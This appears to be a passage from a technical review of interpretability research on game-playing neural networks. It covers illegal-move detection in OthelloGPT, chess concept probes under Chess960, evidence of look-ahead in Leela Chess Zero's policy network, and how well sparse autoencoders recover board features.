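Cao and colleagues examined the rules themselves, distinguishing three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without enclosing any opposing discs, and playing out of turn. OthelloGPT rarely makes any of them. According to the paper's appendix, the 7.1 per cent probability of an illegal move by move 58 is cumulative over all the moves up to that point. Spread evenly, that would be little more than 0.1 per cent per move. When the researchers sampled 1,000 complete games from the model, 11.5 per cent contained an illegal move. The cumulative figure is probably lower because it leaves out each game after its first illegal move.

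To study violations, Cao and colleagues replaced one move in a legal game with an illegal one and recorded the activation at that move. A linear probe on layer 5, counting from 0, distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89 per cent accuracy. Another classified moves as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation with 78 per cent accuracy, against 25 per cent for guessing. It was least accurate on moves to occupied squares, the easiest violation for a person to spot.

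The researchers also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the activation $z$ travels between consecutive moves, $d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2$, and compares this with the average $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for legal games at the same point:

$$g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

A step that is shorter than usual has a positive $g_t$. To score a move, the detector takes the average of $g$ over the four steps starting with that move, subtracts the average over the four steps before it, and multiplies the result by a constant.

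The score had an AUROC of about 0.68, which means that a random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The AUROC was about 0.76 for moves that enclosed nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. Computing the steps from the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 for the best of eight types. The researchers chose the best type on the same 500 games they used to report its AUROC, so the true gain may be smaller.

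The detector is far from practical use. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose, it catches 66 per cent of illegal moves and wrongly flags 32 per cent of legal ones. Only about 2 in every 1,000 of OthelloGPT's own moves are illegal, so over 1,000 moves the detector would catch one or two and raise more than 300 false alarms. Cao and colleagues present the link between step length and illegality as a correlation. The probes also don't establish that OthelloGPT uses a rule to choose moves. Its training data contained no illegal moves, so the probes may instead be detecting its response to an unfamiliar input.

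### Chess concepts after a shuffle

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined whether more abstract knowledge carries over to a new setting. It studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. The model receives the current position as text, so it does not have to reconstruct the board. It plays much worse at Chess960, where the back-rank pieces start in a random order, so memorised openings are useless.

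The researchers trained probes to recognise six strategic concepts in standard positions. They tested the probes on 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept, annotated by players rated above 2200 Elo. They tried three types of probe, and the table gives the accuracy of the best one, which looks for a direction that uses few dimensions of the activation.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
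|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues report a drop of 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns. But the drops in their results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three types of probe. This means much of what the probes had learned still applied.

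The drop is also ambiguous, since a probe trained on standard positions may have learned details specific to them even if the network represents the concept more generally. Training new probes on Chess960 alone did not restore the accuracy, but 40 positions per concept is very little training data for activations with 1,024 dimensions. Accuracy also fell with depth, from 70–85 per cent in the early layers to 50–65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift away from human concepts, but it could equally mean that the late layers keep only the information needed to score a move. The study did not test whether editing a concept changed the network's choice of move, so it does not show that the network uses these concepts in either game.

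### Which kind of world model?

Chawla and colleagues use "world model" for an internal representation that is sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. OthelloGPT trained on random games has a world model in this sense, and successful edits show that it also uses the representation. The case is weaker for the model trained on championship games, because probes recover its board state much less accurately.

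Balogh and Jelasity define a stricter standard, soundness, in terms of behaviour alone. A model is sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence. OthelloGPT fails this standard because its first choice is occasionally illegal. Recovery, as Vafa and colleagues define it, is stricter still, because the model must accept every legal continuation and reject every illegal one. The model trained on random games comes close to both standards on ordinary games but strictly meets neither.

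In reinforcement learning, a world model usually means a component that predicts the next state from a state and a possible action, so that an agent can compare actions before choosing one. Some of OthelloGPT's neurons update its representation of the board after a move, and some directions in its activations mark the discs that the latest move flipped. But these updates follow moves already in the list, and none of the experiments shows the network computing the board that would result from a move it has not yet made.

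## Do chess networks look ahead?

A network looks ahead if it represents moves that may come later and uses them to choose the present one. This would not have helped OthelloGPT, which was trained on random games where no move is better than another, but it can help a network that has to choose good chess moves. There is good evidence that one chess network looks ahead in some sharp positions. The evidence that it searches, meaning that it compares several lines of play before choosing, is much weaker. Even when the right move emerges inside the network, the network sometimes plays a different one.

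### Leela's policy network

Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search program that explores possible continuations. The network guides the search with a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the policy without the search, so the network receives one position and scores every legal move in a single pass. A bot that plays this way has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, well above most amateurs but below the best human players.

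Leela's network has 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and roughly 100 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares has its own residual stream of 768 numbers, and every square can attend to every other. The input gives the current board, turned to face the player, and labels each piece as the player's or the opponent's. OthelloGPT had to learn these relative labels. Each square's input also lists the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, which gives the network part of the geometry of chess from the start.

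The score of a move from a source square $s$ to a target square $t$ depends only on the final vectors at those two squares:

$$\mathrm{logit}(s \to t) = a(h_s)^\top b(h_t),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are small networks. This design led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the middle layers store information about future moves in the same way, on the squares those moves involve.

Looking ahead would help the network with the task it is trained on. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the policy learns from games in which the engine searched before every move. Its training target is the share of visits that the search gave to each possible move. The network has to predict in one pass what the search found by examining many positions. It could do this by working out the consequences of moves, or by recognising patterns that usually go with a good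 search result.

### A filter for difficult positions

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. They count each side's turn as one move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4.

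They then filtered the puzzles with a much weaker network of 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10 per cent and Leela gave each at least 50 per cent. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, which favours lines with an obvious reply. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, remained.

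The filter suits a search for an example of look-ahead, but the results provide little evidence about the other 97.5 per cent of the puzzles or about quiet positions in ordinary games. The filter also favours puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. These make up 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. The effects described below are generally much weaker in the other 17 per cent.

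Positions that are hard for the weak network may also not require look-ahead. Leela has more than 200 times as many parameters and could have learned more patterns. The filter makes look-ahead more likely, but showing that Leela uses it requires evidence from the network's internals.

### The square of a later move

For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues needed a second version of each position in which the winning move no longer works. They generated candidates by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece, and kept those that lowered Leela's probability for the original move below 10 per cent but hardly affected the weak network. This focuses the experiment on what Leela computes and the weak network does not.

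They then patched one square at one layer at a time from the altered position into the original, and measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In early layers, the altered square mattered most, since nothing else in the input had changed. In late layers, the target square of the first move mattered most, because the output head reads it directly. In the middle layers, the target square of the third move also had a large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

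In the example, Leela's choice of a knight move to g6 depends on information stored at h4, where the rook will land two moves later. This is hard to explain with a rule about the knight alone. But this dependence does not yet show that the network represents a sequence of moves, because h4 also matters in the current position. A network using a rule such as "a rook can reach an open line to the king" would store something there too.

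### Links between present and future squares

If look-ahead influences the choice, information has to travel from the later move's square to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn, and L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one carrying information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

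The researchers set this weight to zero and left the head's other 4,095 weights alone. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. But in puzzles where the first and second moves go to different squares, zeroing the single weight had less effect than zeroing all the others. L12H12 may therefore have a different function in those puzzles, and it cannot be Leela's general mechanism for look-ahead.

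Jenner and colleagues identified another set of heads that attend along the moves of particular pieces, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could help work out what the rook would attack from there. To test this, they blocked the information leaving the third move's target square in the heads for the piece that moved there. They kept the link to the piece's source square so that the network could still represent the move. In 60 per cent of puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

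This is the strongest evidence that Leela uses the consequences of a future move, because the lines along which a rook would attack from h4 matter mainly if a rook can get there. A learned rule about rooks and exposed kings could use the same links, but that rule would itself involve a small amount of look-ahead.

### Reading out the later move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's target square, $t_3$, given the first move's target square, $t_1$. They modelled it on the way L12H12 computes its attention. The probe compares the vector at $t_1$ with the vector at every square $y$:

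$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right),$$

where $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. It was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained network with the same architecture. A second probe of the same form predicts the source square.

The high accuracy partly reflects the filter, which leaves mostly lines with a single good continuation. A position with many reasonable replies would have no fixed third move to predict. The untrained network is also a weak baseline because it has no chess knowledge. A network that detected threats but did not look ahead might score well above 15 per cent, since the third move often carries out a threat.

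The probe identifies the later move, and patching and ablation show that the network uses information at the relevant squares. Together, these results are good evidence of look-ahead in the selected puzzles. They do not show what algorithm the network uses, which researchers have described in more detail for networks that solve mazes and Sokoban puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play per position, so they do not claim that Leela compares alternatives.

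### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, often quoted as the limit of the network's look-ahead, the effects were small, and a probe on the trained network did only slightly better than one on an untrained network.

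Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The letters below stand for the squares reached by a player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

| Squares | What happens | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | the opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | strong |
| A, B, C | all three moves go to different squares | moderate |
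| A, C, C | the player captures the piece the opponent just moved | weak |

The same order appeared for moves 1 to 3 and for moves 3 to 5, and less clearly for moves 5 to 7. In several types of puzzle, L12H12 also carried information from the fifth move's square back to the first move's square. Cruz concludes that the network reuses the same mechanism at different distances rather than using a separate rule for each move number, but some types of puzzle did not fit the pattern. L12H12 was more important in lines that end in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, was more important in lines that do not. Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

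### Two lines at once

A test for search needs positions with more than one serious candidate move. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent each and gave a high probability to one continuation of each line. The player's four moves across the two lines also had to land on different squares. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, roughly 600 met these conditions.

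Patching the first square of line B made the first move of line A more likely, and vice versa. This would happen in any network with a softmax output, because probability taken from one move has to go to others. Patching the third move's square in line B often had the same effect, which is more informative because it means Leela's preference for B's first move depends on a square that matters only later in that line. L12H12 also seemed to carry information within each line but not between them.

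These results suggest that Leela can process two lines of play in parallel. But a search program also selects which lines to explore, evaluates the positions where they end and compares those evaluations to choose a move. In Leela, each line could raise the score of its own first move independently, with no comparison until the softmax. The effects also varied between types of puzzle, and the four groups that Cruz plotted contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

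Some of the same experiments show signs of look-ahead along lines that Leela did not choose. Cruz found puzzles in which L12H12 mainly linked the squares of the best line even though Leela ranked another move higher. In a simple hand-built position, Leela missed two ways to force mate in two, but L12H12 still attended weakly to the relevant squares.

### A logit lens for Leela

Sandmann and colleagues studied this gap by using the logit lens to read a move from every layer, but they first had to adapt the method. In most modern transformers, normalisation happens inside the branches that feed the attention modules and MLPs, so the residual stream itself only accumulates additions. Leela normalises the residual stream after every addition:

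$$h'_\ell = \mathrm{LN}\big(c\,h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big), \qquad h_\ell = \mathrm{LN}\big(c\,h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\big),$$

where LN is layer normalisation and $c$ is about 2.34. An activation from the middle of the network has not passed through the later normalisations, so the output head receives it in the wrong format.

The ordinary logit lens is equivalent to setting the outputs of all later attention modules and MLPs to zero. Sandmann and colleagues did this for Leela but kept the later normalisations, recomputing the mean and spread of each vector. They removed the constant offsets that these normalisations add, though keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. They then applied the policy head to all 64 squares. They avoided the tuned lens because its training pushes every layer's reading towards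 the final answer, and they wanted to study how the readings differ from that answer.

To check that the readings are meaningful, the researchers had the layers play chess against each other, always choosing the top move. They also ran each layer as a bot on Lichess. Layers are numbered from 0, and layer 14 is the last.

| Move read after | Elo, tournament between layers | Elo, Lichess rapid games |
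|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Full network | 2268 | 2237 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, barely changes until about layer 10, then climbs steeply. The last layer alone adds nearly 600 points in the tournament. The middle layers' ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking until about layer 12, so their policies are not just less certain versions of the final one.

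### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move is the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played, so that it could complete the winning line. In every Leela network they examined, intermediate layers solved some puzzles that the output did not.

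With so many layers, one will sometimes rank the right move first by luck, but the forgotten puzzles have a lot in common. In a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, 57 per cent of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of the solved ones. In the filtered set, the correct move is a check in 76.9 per cent of cases, and the network replaces it with a quiet move in 68.3 per cent.

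Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the three look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The target square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Removing the single link in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. The probe reached 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles.

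The researchers conclude that look-ahead operates normally in these positions. The results show that it has not broken down, but they describe groups of puzzles and do not show that look-ahead produced each solution. The most direct test covered forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Removing the L12H12 link displaced the correct move in 29.9 per cent of these. In the rest, the solution survived without that link, so other heads or simpler rules must have supported it.

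### One puzzle, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by first capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. Every other move loses. The table tracks this capture and two of the losing moves, a similar-looking capture on h2 that also gives check and a quiet queen retreat to c8.

| Move read after | Queen takes f1 (mates) | Queen takes h2 (loses) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
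|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Full network | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The mating move is already the top choice after the first layer, too early for L12H12 to have contributed. A preference for captures with check would explain the ranking at that point, since the losing capture on h2 comes second. The two captures separate clearly only in layer 12, which contains L12H12. Removing L12H12's link from the third move to the first lowers the final probability of the mating move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. So look-ahead probably helps distinguish the mate from the losing capture, although this test measures its effect on the output, not on layer 12.

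The mating move still ranks first after layer 13, but the last layer replaces it with the retreat. The value output reflects the win only after the first move has been played. It gives Black a 1.4 per cent chance of winning before the queen captures on f1 and 99.8 per cent afterwards.

In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles in the filtered set, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention module, and the final MLP then displaces it from first place. Evidence that look-ahead exists and affects the output therefore does not show that it determines the move.

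### A preference for safety

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe moves. To measure this, they used terms from an older version of the chess program Stockfish that score properties such as king safety in hundredths of a pawn. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how much its policy $\pi_\ell$ would change a score $c$ on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big],$$

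where $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ the position after move $m$. If a layer gives 70 per cent to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30 per cent to one that worsens it by 10, the result is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. Early and middle layers favoured threats and attacks on the opposing king. Later layers put increasing weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

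The researchers then steered the network against these preferences. They calculated the direction in activation space that most increases a given preference in the final policy, averaged it over positions from ordinary games, and added it to or subtracted it from the network's activations. The best result came from giving less weight to the opponent's threats at layer 13. This raised the solve rate on the general puzzle set from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, with the steering strength chosen on one half of the puzzles and tested on the other. The same direction recovered 71.7 per cent of the filtered forgotten puzzles. Random directions had much less effect.

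This is causal evidence that a preference for safe play can determine which of the two moves the network plays. It is weaker evidence that the steering removes the specific process that overrides look-ahead. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, checks or captures, so making the network more aggressive in general should help it solve more puzzles whether or not look-ahead is involved. In the general set, the steered network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no solution from an earlier layer to recover. Steering gained 519 puzzles but lost 129 that the network had previously solved.

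These figures imply that about 450 of the 10,000 general puzzles were forgotten and about 690 were never solved at any layer. Most of Leela's failures on these puzzles therefore occurred without any intermediate layer finding the answer.

### What search would have chosen

Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles to test whether training rewards the safe move in these positions. The search gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network the solution. They suggest that the preference for safe moves works well in the positions Leela usually encounters and carries over to rare ones where it fails. The large gain in playing strength in the last layer fits this explanation.

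The full engine can correct the mistake, but the policy makes this more expensive. At each step, the search explores the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + k\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result found so far after move $a$, $P(a)$ is the policy's probability for it, $N(a)$ is the number of visits it has received and $N$ is the total for all moves. Suppose that $k$ is 2 and the search has made 100 visits. An unvisited move with a probability of 0.4 gets a bonus of 2 × 0.4 × 10 = 8, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets a bonus of 1. A winning move that the policy rates poorly therefore has to wait longer for its first visit.

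When Sandmann and colleagues replaced the final policy with the one from layer 13, the engine needed less search to solve forgotten puzzles. On puzzles the network already solved, the final policy worked better.

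## Do sparse features recover what these networks compute?

Most experiments on OthelloGPT and Leela test for something the researchers had already thought of, such as the owner of a disc or the square of a later move. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a list of features from the activations. Games are good for testing these features because a program can compare each one with the true position. SAEs recover most of the board from Othello and chess models, but seldom with one feature per square. Sparse features have also revealed parts of how a large Leela network computes individual moves, but only in a handful of positions.

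### How an SAE divides up an activation

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + b_d.$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared error plus the penalty on active features, $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$.

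A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. The columns of $D$ must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

Suppose an activation is $h = (3, 4)$, the decoder offset is zero and $\lambda = 1$. The dictionary contains the direction (1, 0) for "B4 is yours", (0, 1) for "C4 is yours" and (0.6, 0.8) for "B4 and C4 are both yours". The SAE can represent the activation with either the two single-square features or the combined one. The table uses the feature strengths that give the lowest loss in each case.

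| Features used | Strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 separately | 2.5 and 3.5 | (2.5, 3.5) | 0.50 | 6.0 | 6.50 |
| The combined feature | 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The combined feature has the lower loss, so if the two squares are often "yours" together, training will favour a feature for the pair, even if the network stores the squares separately. The feature for B4 is then needed only when B4 is "yours" and C4 is not.

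In this example, a strength of 5 would reproduce the activation exactly, but the penalty lowers it to 4.5, a side effect called shrinkage. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reduced shrinkage by replacing the penalty with $\lambda \sum_i z_i^p$ and lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. As $p$ approaches 0, every active feature adds about the same penalty regardless of its strength. Another solution, Top-K, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest strengths.

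### Nine features out of 180

In 2024, a researcher tested whether an SAE would find, without labels, the 192 directions of an ordinary Othello probe. In an OthelloGPT he trained himself, the probe directions detected 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state with an AUROC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. The other 12 combinations belong to the four central squares.

Only nine of the 1,024 features in an SAE trained on the activations after layer 6 reached the same standard. All nine detected whether a square was empty, which the network can compute from the list of moves without tracking flips. The best feature for disc ownership had an AUROC of 0.86 and concerned a corner, where discs never flip. When the researcher used earlier layers and gave the encoder and decoder separate weights, 33 features reached the standard.

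The low count may be partly due to the model, which had much less training than the original OthelloGPT and chose an illegal move about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent for the original. Linear probes trained on it misclassified about 10 per cent of squares. But another team reported very similar results for SAEs trained on the original model, so the weaker model is unlikely to be the main cause.

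The test also required a single feature to detect each state of a square. One of the SAE's features was most active when all the squares from F2 to F6 held white discs. That feature carries information about five squares, but it detects any one of them poorly because it misses every position where that square is white and the rest of the line is not.

### Two ways to score a dictionary

Karvonen and colleagues developed two measures that separate these possibilities. They trained more than 500 SAEs on the original OthelloGPT and more than 500 on a chess model that Karvonen had trained on game records. Their measures use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

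$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Precision is the share of a feature's activations in which a property, such as "there is a knight on f3", is true. Recall is the share of positions with that property in which the feature is active.

The first measure, coverage, finds the best single feature for each property $g$ in a list $G$ and averages the scores:

$$\mathrm{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,t} F_1(i, t; g).$$

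Here feature $i$ counts as active if its strength is above a fraction $t$ of its maximum.

Board reconstruction allows several features to jointly identify a property of the board. In 1,000 games, the researchers found every feature that indicated a property with at least 95 per cent precision. In another 1,000 games, they predicted a property whenever any of its features was active, then compared the predicted board with the true one.

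Suppose C4 is "yours" in half the positions where B4 is "yours". One feature detects positions where both squares are "yours", and another detects positions where B4 is but C4 is not. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 for "B4 is yours", so the best single F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. Together, the two features detect every case, which gives a reconstruction score of 1.

The trained models show the same contrast:

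| Game and measure | SAE on an untrained network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In Othello, the SAE features contain most of the information about the board, but they do not divide it by square. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen's post about the work, gives an example from chess. When feature 172 is active at all, there is a white knight on f3 98 per cent of the time. When it is above half its maximum strength, there is also a black bishop on g4 98 per cent of the time. The feature seems to represent a common arrangement of pieces.

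Untrained networks score low, so a large dictionary and a search through labelled games are not enough to reconstruct the board. However, the table reports the best SAE for each measure, so a typical SAE does worse. In chess, SAEs score 0.13 below probes, perhaps because they lose some information about the board. The gap may also come from the reconstruction rule, which ignores every feature below 95 per cent precision, while a probe can combine weak evidence from the whole activation.

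Scores also depend on which properties are counted. Karvonen and colleagues left out chess pieces on their starting squares, because a network can predict many of them from how far the game has gone. Under this rule, an SAE trained on activations after the first layer, which contain very little information about the board, scored 0.01 on reconstruction. It would have scored 0.52 with those pieces included.

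Among more abstract properties, reconstruction scored 0.92 for whether a player could capture en passant (a special pawn capture available for only one turn) and 0.20 for whether a piece was pinned. The low score for pins is ambiguous because the chess model may not represent pins at all. Karvonen also points out that nobody knows what coverage a perfect SAE should have. If the network represents arrangements of pieces, a faithful SAE would have coverage well below 1.

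Both measures test what features indicate, not whether the network uses them. In the chess model that Davis and colleagues edited, edits based on SAEs worked much less well than those based on linear probes.

### The effect of layer and scale

An SAE is trained on one layer, so it can miss information that the network uses earlier. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained SAEs and linear probes at all eight layers of an OthelloGPT model. They counted how often each square appeared among the features that best detected a square's state, across 10 random starting points. Corners and edges stood out in layer 1, while layers 2 and 4 showed more activity around the centre, where discs flip often. The linear probes became more accurate with depth.

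Du and colleagues conclude that SAEs separate the network's features better than linear probes do, but their maps do not compare the two methods on equal terms. The SAE map counts features that detect the state of a square. The probe map counts MLP neurons whose weights have a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe's direction, so it depends on the neurons as well as the probe. Karvonen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by scoring both methods on the same task, and the probes were more accurate.

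Du and colleagues also looked for features that indicate whether a disc is stable, meaning that no later move can flip it. They found most of these in layers 2 to 4, but the results varied with the SAE's starting point. They acknowledge that the features may just detect edges and corners. Their labels add to the doubt, because they count any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, whatever the colours. A black disc beside a white corner can still flip if White plays on its other side.

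Even at a single layer, the scale of the input affects what an SAE learns. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied this at the output head, which amplifies some directions more than others. If the head multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the logits as an equal error along the second, so an SAE trained on the logits will concentrate on the first direction. Xiao and Wilson removed the scaling but kept all the information that affects the choice of action.

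They tested the method on artificial data made from 16 known directions in an eight-dimensional space, with two directions active in each sample. They amplified the strongest direction 100 times as much as the weakest. They then matched each learned direction to a true one and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Where the true features were sparse | SAE trained on scaled data | SAE trained with scaling removed |
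|---|---|---|
| Before the scaling | 0.503 | 0.836 |
| After the scaling | 0.836 | 0.482 |

An SAE can miss the true features even when its input contains all the information about them. Neither scale is always better, and researchers do not know where in a real network the features are sparse.

Xiao and Wilson also trained SAEs on policies for a bargaining game and Goofspiel, a card game with hidden bids. Removing the scaling raised the share of logit variance that the SAE explained from 0.880 to 0.914 in the bargaining game and from 0.765 to 0.864 in Goofspiel. But better reconstruction does not guarantee more useful features. When they tested small language models on labelled texts, the best raw coordinate detected the labels better than the best SAE feature in all 18 settings. The Othello and chess SAEs used activations from before the output head, so this scaling does not directly explain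 their low coverage.

### Features in an agent that must guess a rule

In the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent has to infer something that the board never shows. It sorts coloured shapes into four buckets, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects each move. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on episodes that followed one of two rules:

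| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape has the same bucket under both rules, so one well-chosen move reveals which rule applies. The agent often starts with a move that fits rule 2 and switches to rule 1 if the game rejects it. Its weights stay fixed during an episode, so it must infer the rule from the recorded moves in its input.

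Tan and colleagues trained an SAE on the activations from which the agent chooses its moves, with an extra term in the loss:

$$\lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1 + 0.1\, \lVert G(z) - \ell \rVert_2^2.$$

The linear map $G$ predicts the agent's action logits $\ell$ from the features. The extra term encourages the SAE to keep information about the chosen action.

For each chosen shape or bucket, the researchers grouped all the features with a precision of at least 80 per cent. On average, at least one feature in the group was active in 78.5 per cent of the decisions involving a given shape and in all the decisions involving a given bucket. The bucket result is weaker than it appears because the features' false positives add up. When any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51.3 per cent of the time.

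Two features correspond more closely to the hidden rule. One is active when the agent begins an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1. These moves succeed about half the time, as expected if the agent is guessing that rule 2 applies. The other is active when the agent sends a square to bucket 2. These moves are consistently correct, which suggests the agent has already identified rule 1.

But both features also describe the chosen action, which the extra loss term rewards. The scores cover shapes and buckets but not the rule itself. A more direct test would remove the features that become active after a rejection and check whether the agent returns to its first guess.

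### From features to a computation

SAE features describe an activation at one point in the network. To explain a decision, researchers also need to know how features affect one another and the output.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained SAEs on pairs of game trajectories to find features related to a chess network's plans. The analysis is mainly qualitative, with some checks for spurious correlations. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report features for forks and pins in a chess transformer whose tokens are board squares. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which one feature can contribute to the outputs of several MLP layers, so it doesn't have to be learned separately for each layer.

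The fullest decomposition so far is in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* by Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) (not the Lin and colleagues who studied OthelloGPT's rules of thumb). They believe they are the first to decompose both the MLPs and the attention modules of a whole transformer this way. They cite He and colleagues (2024), who used dictionary learning to look for circuits in OthelloGPT without activation patching.

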